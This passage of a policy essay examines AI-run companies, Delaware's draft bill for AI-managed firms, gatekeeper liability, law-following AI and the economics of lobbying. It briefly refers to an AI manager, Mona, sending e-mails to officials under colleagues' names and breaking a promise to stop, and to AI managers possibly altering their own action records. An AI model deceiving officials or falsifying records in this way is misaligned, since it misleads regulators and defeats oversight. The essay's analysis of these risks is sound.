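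Arbel and his co-authors propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company run by AI systems but owned by identifiable humans. Each of its actions would carry the company's unique digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other agents. A contract without the certificate would not bind the company. Investigators could trace any action with the certificate to the owner, who might be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

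The certificate would help officials identify the firm behind a message. An agency could require one on AI-written comments, which would stop an honest A-corp from being mistaken for a crowd of citizens. A dishonest firm could still leave the certificate off and sign a stranger's name, so the agency would also have to check people's identities.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to behave lawfully even if their AI managers don't care about the law. An A-corp that pays damages loses money and computing power that its managers need for their own goals, so the managers would have reason to take precautions. That reasoning applies to fraud and negligence but not to the 1,500-watt amendment, because firms don't owe damages for persuading a legislator.

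### Delaware's draft bill

More than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered in Delaware (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Several states already recognize businesses that run on blockchain software, but Delaware's proposal would let an AI agent be a company's legal manager. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, calls such a business an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

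An AIC would have exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware company, and could have any lawful purpose except banking. The trial would run for 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test. During the trial, an AIC could test its business only with other organizations, so the heater firm could sell to shops but not to households.

The draft contains nothing about lobbying or political spending. An AIC could do whatever is "necessary or convenient" for its stated business, and a heater company could plausibly claim that this includes arguing about heater rules. Before dealing with a business partner, an AIC would have to disclose that it is part of a trial and explain how to complain, but it would not have to give this notice to legislators or to agencies that receive its comments. Its name would still have to include "AIC" or the full phrase, so an attentive official would know what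 it was.

The draft requires the member to sign the founding certificate and every later filing with the state under penalty of perjury. An authorized agent may sign for the member, but the draft does not specify whether that agent can be software. A member that is a company must name a living human being as its representative.

An AI-run firm also needs a person to start a lawsuit, in addition to the licensed lawyer that any company needs in federal court. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and the entrepreneur John Nay wrote in Fortune that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", but under the June draft only the member, who owns the company, may start a lawsuit to enforce its rights. The owner could approve every suit his agents suggested, though he would have to know about each one.

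The AI manager would have to document every action in a signed record, which the state could demand to see. State representative Krista Griffith said an attorney would review these records, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The law firm Fasken describes limits that developers would build into the AI, which would check them before acting. The June draft includes neither the attorney review nor the built-in limits, so they may come from a later version or from planned regulations. Fasken also asks, in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), how anyone could rely on the records if the AI manager can alter them.

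The draft also presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it can derive from its training and abilities, and that it intends its acts and their foreseeable consequences. These presumptions would make it easier to prove that an AIC set out to mislead a state agency, but they would not settle whose knowledge counts when an agent breaks federal election law.

The owner would generally not be liable for the company's debts or acts. He would lose this protection if the company had too little money, if he used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if he let it do business that he should have known was outside its stated purpose. If an AIC's agent bribed an inspector without the owner's knowledge, the company would be liable and the state could close it, but an owner who had put in enough money would probably lose only that money. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, told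 Delaware Public Media that he thinks the protection will encourage the use of riskier models.

The trial would itself give companies seeking corrosive capture a way to get rules relaxed. Each applicant could list any state laws, regulations or licenses it wanted to escape, apart from criminal and consumer protection law. The agency that enforces a rule could refuse to waive it. Otherwise a committee with ten voting members, chaired by the secretary of state, would decide. Nobody could appeal its decision in court, and the applications would not be public records. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, told Spotlight Delaware that the state would find out which exemptions companies wanted when they applied.

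### Who shaped the draft

Nay, who tested language models as lobbyists in 2023, now runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes laws and regulations into AI systems. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced that Norm Ai would lead a public-private partnership to develop the framework for industry. They argued that a ban on AI-run businesses would fail, and that such businesses would move offshore if no American state gave them a legal form. They also invited companies that build AI agents to help develop the rules.

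Nay does not sit on the subcommittee that produced the draft. The principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger. The state paid Nay's company, Norm Ai, $10,000 for consulting in September 2026, according to Delaware Public Media. When reporters asked that month whether the state was paying Norm Ai and what agreements they had, the Department of State declined to answer, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*.

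TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on October 26. Comer was concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, and he raised the risk of "regulatory capture", in which hidden interests use state AI rules to lock out competitors. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that he asked for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by November 9. Five days before the midterm elections, Meyer said he would wait until "the political winds die down".

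There is little evidence of capture so far. The only known payment is small and came three months after the June draft. Spotlight Delaware found no clear sign that a large company or lobbying group had asked for the trial, though in April the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the state's project.

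Delaware also has a financial motive. Taxes and fees from companies registered there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. To attract those fees, the state might offer companies generous terms without any of them lobbying, which would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. But closed records and decisions that no court can review would make later favors to particular companies hard to detect.

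Comer will probably not pursue the matter as chairman for long. Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so his party loses control of the committee in January. Delaware's wider AI Commission still had questions about the draft at the end of October. By November 30 the bill was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027, according to Fasken.

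### When a gatekeeper can stop a firm

In 1986, the law professor Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions for making gatekeepers responsible for preventing misconduct. Penalties on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter serious misconduct. Gatekeepers must not already have enough reason of their own to step in. They must be able and willing to stop the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else it could hire. The law must be able to get them to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

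AI-run firms meet Kraakman's first condition well, since a fine may not deter the owner and the firm has no staff who fear for their jobs. Fasken reports that critics of the Delaware plan argue that much deterrence comes from people's reputations, consciences and professional duties. Any employee of a hundred-person company might refuse an order or call a reporter, but the heater firm has only the few people it hires, so their refusals matter more.

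When one person refuses, the firm can often find somebody else. Suppose 95 of every 100 lawyers would refuse a dubious suit. An owner who asks ten lawyers has about a 40% chance of finding one who accepts. If the owner's AI agents write to 100 lawyers in an afternoon, the chance rises to more than 99%. Lawyers must generally keep a would-be client's secrets, so those who refuse usually can't warn the others.

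Lobbyists with good contacts are harder to replace and have more to lose. If the heater firm asked such a lobbyist to pass on a false supplier quote, she would have good reason to refuse, and the firm could not easily replace her. So a firm's need for someone officials trust may restrain it more than a rule requiring a licensed person's signature.

Even a careful gatekeeper may know too little about what the firm is doing. The heater firm's lawyer sees the brief but not the 200 analyses that the firm's AI agents ran before choosing three to publish. Its lobbyist sees only the three published analyses, the treasurer of its super PAC sees the bank transfers, and the owner may see none of this. AI also makes it easy to answer a gatekeeper's questions with long, convincing documents that she may not have time to check.

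A nominal executive, a person who holds a title or signs for a firm in which AI systems make the decisions, is the weakest gatekeeper. Almost anyone could do the job, he relies on what the agents send him, and he loses his salary if he stops signing. The risk of perjury gives him a reason to check that a filing is accurate, but not to ask whether the firm should be seeking a weaker safety rule. Licensed professionals can also fail as gatekeepers, as the New York lawyer did when he let the people he was supposed to check file papers under his login.

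Delaware's draft would require every AIC to have a registered agent, a business that accepts legal papers on its behalf, and that agent would have to serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs. This rule is useful because the agent would have other customers to lose if a court barred it for dishonesty. But the agent only forwards papers, so it would have little chance to stop a campaign. A similar rule for people who sign lobbying reports or serve as treasurers might do more.

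### AI systems that refuse to break the law

Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed in 2025 that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal acts, even when those acts would serve the people the agents work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary, explains that the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency. Human agents have to obey the law whatever their employer orders, which prevents the employer from profiting by having somebody else break it.

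Software like this would be better informed than a hired lawyer, because it would do the work itself. If Mona, the café manager, had been software of this kind, she would probably not have written to officials under her colleagues' names. Such an agent would refuse to pay 20 contractors to donate for the owner, or to offer an inspector cash. It would refuse at every step and at any hour, without the firm needing extra staff.

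Unless the law required such systems, the owner could still switch to a model without that training, just as he could look for a more obliging lawyer. He could also divide the work so that no agent saw the whole crime, with one collecting names, another writing letters and a third filing them. Present systems are not reliable enough either, as Mona's broken promise to stop showed. If thousands of firms relied on the same model, one weakness could affect all of them, whereas a dishonest lawyer serves only her own clients.

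Some crimes also depend on intent. A $3,500 contribution to a senator is legal if the owner supports her and a bribe if he gives it in exchange for her vote. The agent that makes the payment may not have the information to tell which it is. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legal concepts such as intent do not transfer easily to AI systems.

The bigger gap is that most of the influence described so far is legal. A law-following agent could still draft the 1,500-watt amendment or file a hundred true technical comments that take an agency months to answer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* argues that laws written for people may be inadequate when an act is harmless from a person but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. If the heater firm's agent checked whether it had to register before e-mailing 5,000 congressional offices, it would find that the law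 refers to an "individual" and could reasonably conclude that it did not have to register.

A developer could train agents to follow the purpose of a law as well as its wording. The Lobbying Disclosure Act is meant to let the public see who is paying to influence officials, so an agent trained this way might tell the owner to register even if the wording didn't require it. But people often disagree about a law's purpose, so the developer would be choosing among their views for every firm that used its model. If the developer also lobbied Congress, it would have a stake in some of those choices.

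## Whether cheap AI labor makes human connections more valuable

A firm can usually replace a lawyer who quits, but it may never find another lobbyist whose calls the committee chair returns. Many people in the lobbying business expect AI to make such lobbyists more valuable. They argue that if every company can get a good analysis of a bill for a few cents, analysis will no longer give anyone an advantage, and companies will compete for people who can reach the chair. According to Gongwer's *The Lobbyist's AI Moment* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI tools to lobbyists, people who sell relationships and judgment will flourish, while those who sell access to data are most at risk.

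The economist Alex Imas makes a broader version of the argument. In his MIT FutureTech essay *What will be scarce?*, he starts by asking what stays scarce once machines can make most things cheaply. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that one candidate is the "relational sector", meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. A trusted lobbyist's work may belong there, since officials value her word partly because she has a career to lose.

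### A simple model of influence

How much a connected lobbyist gains from cheap analysis depends on how easily analysis can replace her, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means that a firm needs two inputs in fixed proportions. For example, the lobbyist's 50 spare hours limited the heater firm to ten campaigns a year, however cheap its drafting became. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one input can replace the other.

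The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function turns this into arithmetic. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* is one of many works that use it, in that case for *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026)'s example of an analyst working with software. Let L be a firm's cognitive labor, R its connections and σ the elasticity. If both inputs have equal weight, the firm's influence is

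$$I = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}R^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Suppose L and R both start at 1, so influence is also 1. AI then raises L to 100 while R stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, influence is the reciprocal of the average of the two inputs' reciprocals (0.01 and 1), which is 1/0.505, or about 1.98. With an elasticity of 2, influence is the square of the average of their square roots (10 and 1), which is 5.5², or about 30.

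| Elasticity | Influence after AI (1 before) | Share due to connections (50% before) | Value of a little more connection, compared with before | Influence left if the lobbyist quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 3.9 times | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 10 times | 0 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 5.5 times | 25 |

The share due to connections is the amount of connections times the influence that each small addition would add per unit, divided by the firm's total influence. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured influence in such units and the equal weights are arbitrary.

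A little more connection becomes more valuable in every row, so people who predict that AI will make connections more valuable could be right at any of these elasticities. The dispute is about shares and bargaining power. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm loses all its influence if its lobbyist quits. With an elasticity of 2, it keeps 25 of its 30 units without her, whereas before AI it would have lost three quarters of its influence. She could still charge more than she used to, because the five units she adds are worth more than what she added before, but the firm could afford to refuse.

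The model also assumes that the firm would benefit from more influence. If it only wants as much influence as it had, perhaps because it cares about one amendment, it needs about half as many connections as before at an elasticity of 0.5, and none at an elasticity of 2.

The elasticity for lobbying is unknown. The economists Jones and Tonetti think the elasticity among tasks across the economy is well below one, so that output depends on the tasks people still do slowly. Estimates for particular activities can change greatly with the method. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports an elasticity between computing power and cognitive labor of 2.58 when the calculation uses total computing power, and about zero when it uses large experiments near the frontier. Influence is harder to measure than computing power, so an estimate for lobbying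 would probably be even less reliable.

Cheap AI labor could also increase the supply of connections. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that automating some of a worker's tasks can raise her income by making the remaining ones more valuable, partly because she can spend more time on them. A lobbyist who no longer writes memos has more time to meet with legislative staff, but the staff won't have more time for lobbyists unless AI saves them time too.

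### Rivals with the same tools

The heater firm's opponents can buy the same AI. Suppose the company that makes the new cut-off switch wants the early deadline and has twice the heater firm's connections, and that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its influence.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the heater firm starts with a 43% chance. If it gets AI before the switch maker does, its chance rises to 60%. Once the switch maker catches up, the heater firm's chance falls to 34%, lower than before either firm had AI, because cheap labor has made the switch maker's extra connections matter more.

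With an elasticity of 2, however, the heater firm's chance rises from 41% to 95% while it alone has AI, then falls to 48% when both firms do. The switch maker's connections matter less than before because both sides have so much analysis that an extra friend in Congress adds little. So the common argument that rivals' AI will cancel out and leave connections to decide the result holds only if analysis is a poor substitute for connections. If the elasticity is exactly 1, equal gains in labor leave the odds unchanged.

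Rivals seem to be catching up quickly. In AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 57% of American political consultants said they used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. Campaign consultants differ somewhat from lobbyists, and the respondents may not be typical, but an advantage from adopting AI early probably won't last long.

Lawsuits offer a precedent for both sides spending more without either gaining. According to an article in Lawfare, litigants did not save money on exchanging evidence when documents became digital, because they used the flood of new documents to put more work on their opponents. The article adds that judges and other human decision-makers still limit how fast a case can go. Officials' time limits lobbying in a similar way, and theories reviewed in *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) describe groups competing for access to policymakers who are short of time.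 If ten companies want the same half-hour meeting, only one can have it, even if all ten write better briefing papers.

### What the lobbying boom shows

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 AI lobbyists and put AI lobbyists' share of all federal lobbyists at 11% in 2022 and 26% in 2025.

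These figures measure lobbying about AI, not how much lobbyists use it. They also overstate the work devoted to AI. Bloomberg Government counted the full fee on any filing that mentioned one of a list of terms, including "robotics" and "internet of things", even if the client was also paying for help with taxes, though it left out companies' in-house lobbyists. The headcount has a similar weakness. From 2022 to 2025, the number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 2,238, but the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036, so many of the "AI lobbyists" were probably established lobbyists who had added a subject. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) that anyone who had lobbied on tech policy had probably rebranded as an AI lobbyist.

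AI companies' own spending on lobbyists is better evidence, since these companies have plenty of cheap cognitive labor. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up almost 70%, and Anthropic spent $3.1 million, up more than 330%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). At Meta, 73% of the 89 in-house lobbying staff had worked on Capitol Hill, according to cainhillier's *Capitol Hill Climbing*. Coretsu, a startup that sells AI tools to government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in a single quarter, according to an article posted by the lobbying firm Mehlman Consulting. Coretsu would have had good reason to use its own software instead if that could have won over its customers' bosses. But AI policy became much more important to these companies over the same period, so their spending does not show that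 AI tools raised the price of a lobbyist.

The clearest gains went to firms close to President Trump. According to Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026), revenue at Ballard Partners, whose founder has raised money for Trump since 2016, rose from $19.6 million in 2024 to $88.3 million in 2025. Revenue at Checkmate Government Relations, whose managing partner hunts with Donald Trump Jr., rose from $70,000 to $22.2 million. The seven connected firms that the report highlights grew from a combined total of about $94 million to $296 million. Their growth made up about a third of the increase in all lobbying firms' revenue, which rose 26% to $2.84 billion. Revenue at Avōq, a bipartisan firm co-founded by a Democratic lobbyist, fell by about 6%.

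A connection of this kind can get executives a lunch with the president, which even an excellent written comment could not. CBS News' *Susie Wiles' old lobbying firm, which has made $186 million under Trump* (2026) recounts a lunch, reported by The New York Times, where Brian Ballard and tobacco executives met Trump at his golf club. During the lunch, Trump called health officials to complain about the Food and Drug Administration. A week later, the agency issued guidance that could let big tobacco companies sell flavored vapes. One of Ballard's clients, a subsidiary of Reynolds American, had given $5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC on April 30, shortly before the guidance came out in May. The White House has suggested that the donation had nothing to do with the decision, and Ballard says his firm did not lobby the White House to authorize fruit-flavored vapes. The order of events doesn't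 settle whether they are right.

A new firm also cannot build such ties quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Trump White House Lobbying Requires Shared Mission, Battle Scars* argues that the president's staff trust people who stood by them through investigations and impeachments, and that being a Republican matters little by itself.

### Why the boom does not settle the question

Ballard's competitors could buy the same AI tools, so the tools cannot explain why its revenue more than quadrupled while Avōq's fell. The difference is good evidence that connections matter, but poor evidence that AI made them matter more, because the president changed in the same year.

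Trump also changed how the government makes decisions. Filings reporting lobbying of the White House and the president's executive office rose by more than 70% in 2025. On some issues, only people with access to the West Wing or Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, have real influence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate America Retools Lobbying Strategies in Trump 2.0* (2026). Cato Institute's *Tariffs Don’t Drain the Swamp—They Fill It* (2026) blames tariffs in particular, because officials can grant exemptions product by product. The number of clients paying Ballard to lobby on trade or tariffs rose from 10 to 44 in a year. But Cato estimates that this work brought in only about a tenth of the firm's income from the start of 2025 to September 2026, so tariffs explain only part of its growth.

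The number of federal lobbyists grew by about 5% in 2025, while lobbying firms' revenue grew much faster. Rising pay for scarce lobbyists would produce that gap, but so would a surge of anxious clients or AI tools that let each lobbyist serve more clients.

Lobbyists' own statements add little because lobbyists sell the skills they describe as irreplaceable. Christian von Donat, a vice-president at a Canadian lobbying firm, told Cnockaert that he does not see AI replacing the ability to build relationships, but he also said he had not used common tools such as ChatGPT. Rich Gold, who runs the lobbying practice at Holland & Knight, said in Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises* that nothing can replace the ability to walk into a room and read it. Both may be right, and they know the work better than most economists do.

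A better test would repeat older studies with newer data. In data ending in 2008, lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when he left office. Lobbyists whose senators left after 2023 should lose a larger share if AI and connections are poor substitutes, and a smaller share if AI can do much of what the connection did. Researchers could also check whether the premium clients pay for a connected lobbyist over a specialist has grown. They would need to compare Congress with the White House, or issues where AI is useful with issues where it isn't, to separate the effect of AI from the effect of Trump.

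### How connections could lose value

Officials may let AI do more of their reading. If a staff member asks a model to summarize 40 position papers and recommend three people to meet, a lobbyist's friendship with that staff member matters only if the staff member overrides the list. Influence would then shift toward whoever writes text that the model ranks highly, or toward the company that built the model. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about persuasion, arguing that even if everyone in a contest has equal access to the most capable AI, power could pass to the companies that build and control it.

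AI could also make meetings less scarce. If a chief of staff has ten half-hour meetings a week and AI saves her five hours of reading, she could hold ten more. The eleventh company in line would then no longer need a personal connection to get a meeting. But she might just as easily spend the time on constituents or work fewer hours.

More radically, software could itself earn officials' trust, perhaps through a long record of accurate filings. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues, against Jones and Tonetti's view of growth, that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak link is no longer human labor. In the influence model, if AI raised both connections and labor from 1 to 100, influence would reach 100 at every elasticity, and a person with one unit of connection would add almost nothing. But AI agents have so far given officials reasons for distrust,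 such as the e-mails Mona sent under other people's names. Even if officials came to trust AI-run firms, each firm would face rivals with the same advantage.

Public anger over corruption could push officials back toward formal channels. The Korea Times column *Susie Wiles' exit won't fix Trump's corruption problem* (2026) cites exit polls in which 90% of midterm voters called corruption a major factor in their vote for Congress. The column supports the Drain the Swamp Act, which would make lobbyists who enter government wait two years before influencing matters that involve their former clients. It also asks Congress to require disclosure of lobbying contacts. Robert Garcia, the incoming Democratic chairman of the House Oversight Committee, has said he will look into a former administration official's claims about Ballard's influence on the White House, which Ballard denies. Officials who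 expect to answer a committee's questions about their meetings may prefer that companies contact them in writing.

Steel tariffs show how much the procedure matters. Until February 2025, companies could apply under published rules to have products excluded from the tariffs. The administration ended that process and created a discretionary one in which domestic producers could ask for wider tariffs. An AI-run firm could prepare a good application under published rules without knowing anyone in the department, but where an official can decide without giving reasons, it would want somebody like Ballard. So the elasticity probably varies by decision, and governments can change it. A legislature could make connections less valuable by requiring agencies to publish their criteria and reasons, though that would make it more valuable to flood agencies with filings.

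### Juniors, former officials and rich clients

The lobbying trade could lose jobs even if its best-connected people earn more. Von Donat has heard of AI taking over work that newcomers usually do, and he expects fewer openings for young political staff who want to become consultants. Miller, a lobbyist, told Law360 that he worries about people at lobbying firms who do a lot of research. New hires have traditionally started by monitoring bills and hearings, then taken on clients. Chris Moffatt Armes, who sells monitoring software, acknowledged to Cnockaert that firms will have to decide what they want from new hires who no longer do that work. If firms stop hiring them, fewer people will spend their twenties getting to know legislative staff, and connections could become scarcer in the 2030s for a reason unrelated to how officials behave.

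Former officials would then be in the best position, since they make their contacts in government and not at a lobbying firm. LegiStorm's *Congress and state legislatures 2025 in review* counted 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45% more than in 2024. This larger supply should hold down the average fee, but it adds few people whom a particular chair trusts. Those contacts also lose value when power shifts. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026) reports that lobbyists working on AI policy were already turning from the White House to Congress in March 2026. Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman who now lobbies, relied on colleagues with Trump ties in 2025. Her party's victory in November should make her own contacts more valuable, since she entered the House in the same year as Hakeem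 Jeffries, the Democratic leader.

Large lobbying firms can spread this risk by employing people from both parties, which a former aide working alone can't do. But if their other attraction is a research department, they will have less to offer once software can do that work. Stewart Jeffries spent seven years as an antitrust lawyer on the House Judiciary Committee and now runs a small firm whose clients include Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber. With software to read bills and draft memos, more people like him could work alone and keep fees they would have to share at a big firm. Moffatt Armes expects AI tools to help small firms and nonprofits in the same way.

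A rich AI-run firm could outbid others for such people, but it might not keep much of the gain. Suppose AI saves the heater firm and a rival $100,000 a year each on analysis. Both want to hire the former aide closest to the chair, who will work on the switch rule for only one of them. If each is willing to spend its whole saving on her, the bidding raises her fee by close to $100,000, and nearly all of the winner's saving goes to her. A richer firm would win the bidding but still pay almost as much. A safety group with the same software and no money to bid would have excellent analysis but nobody to deliver it to the chair.

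The aide may also care about more than the fee. She has more offers than she has time for, so she can choose among clients, and she would be vouching for whichever one she took. The heater firm might have to pay extra because she would rather introduce the chair to a manufacturer with a factory in his district than to a company with no staff for him to meet.
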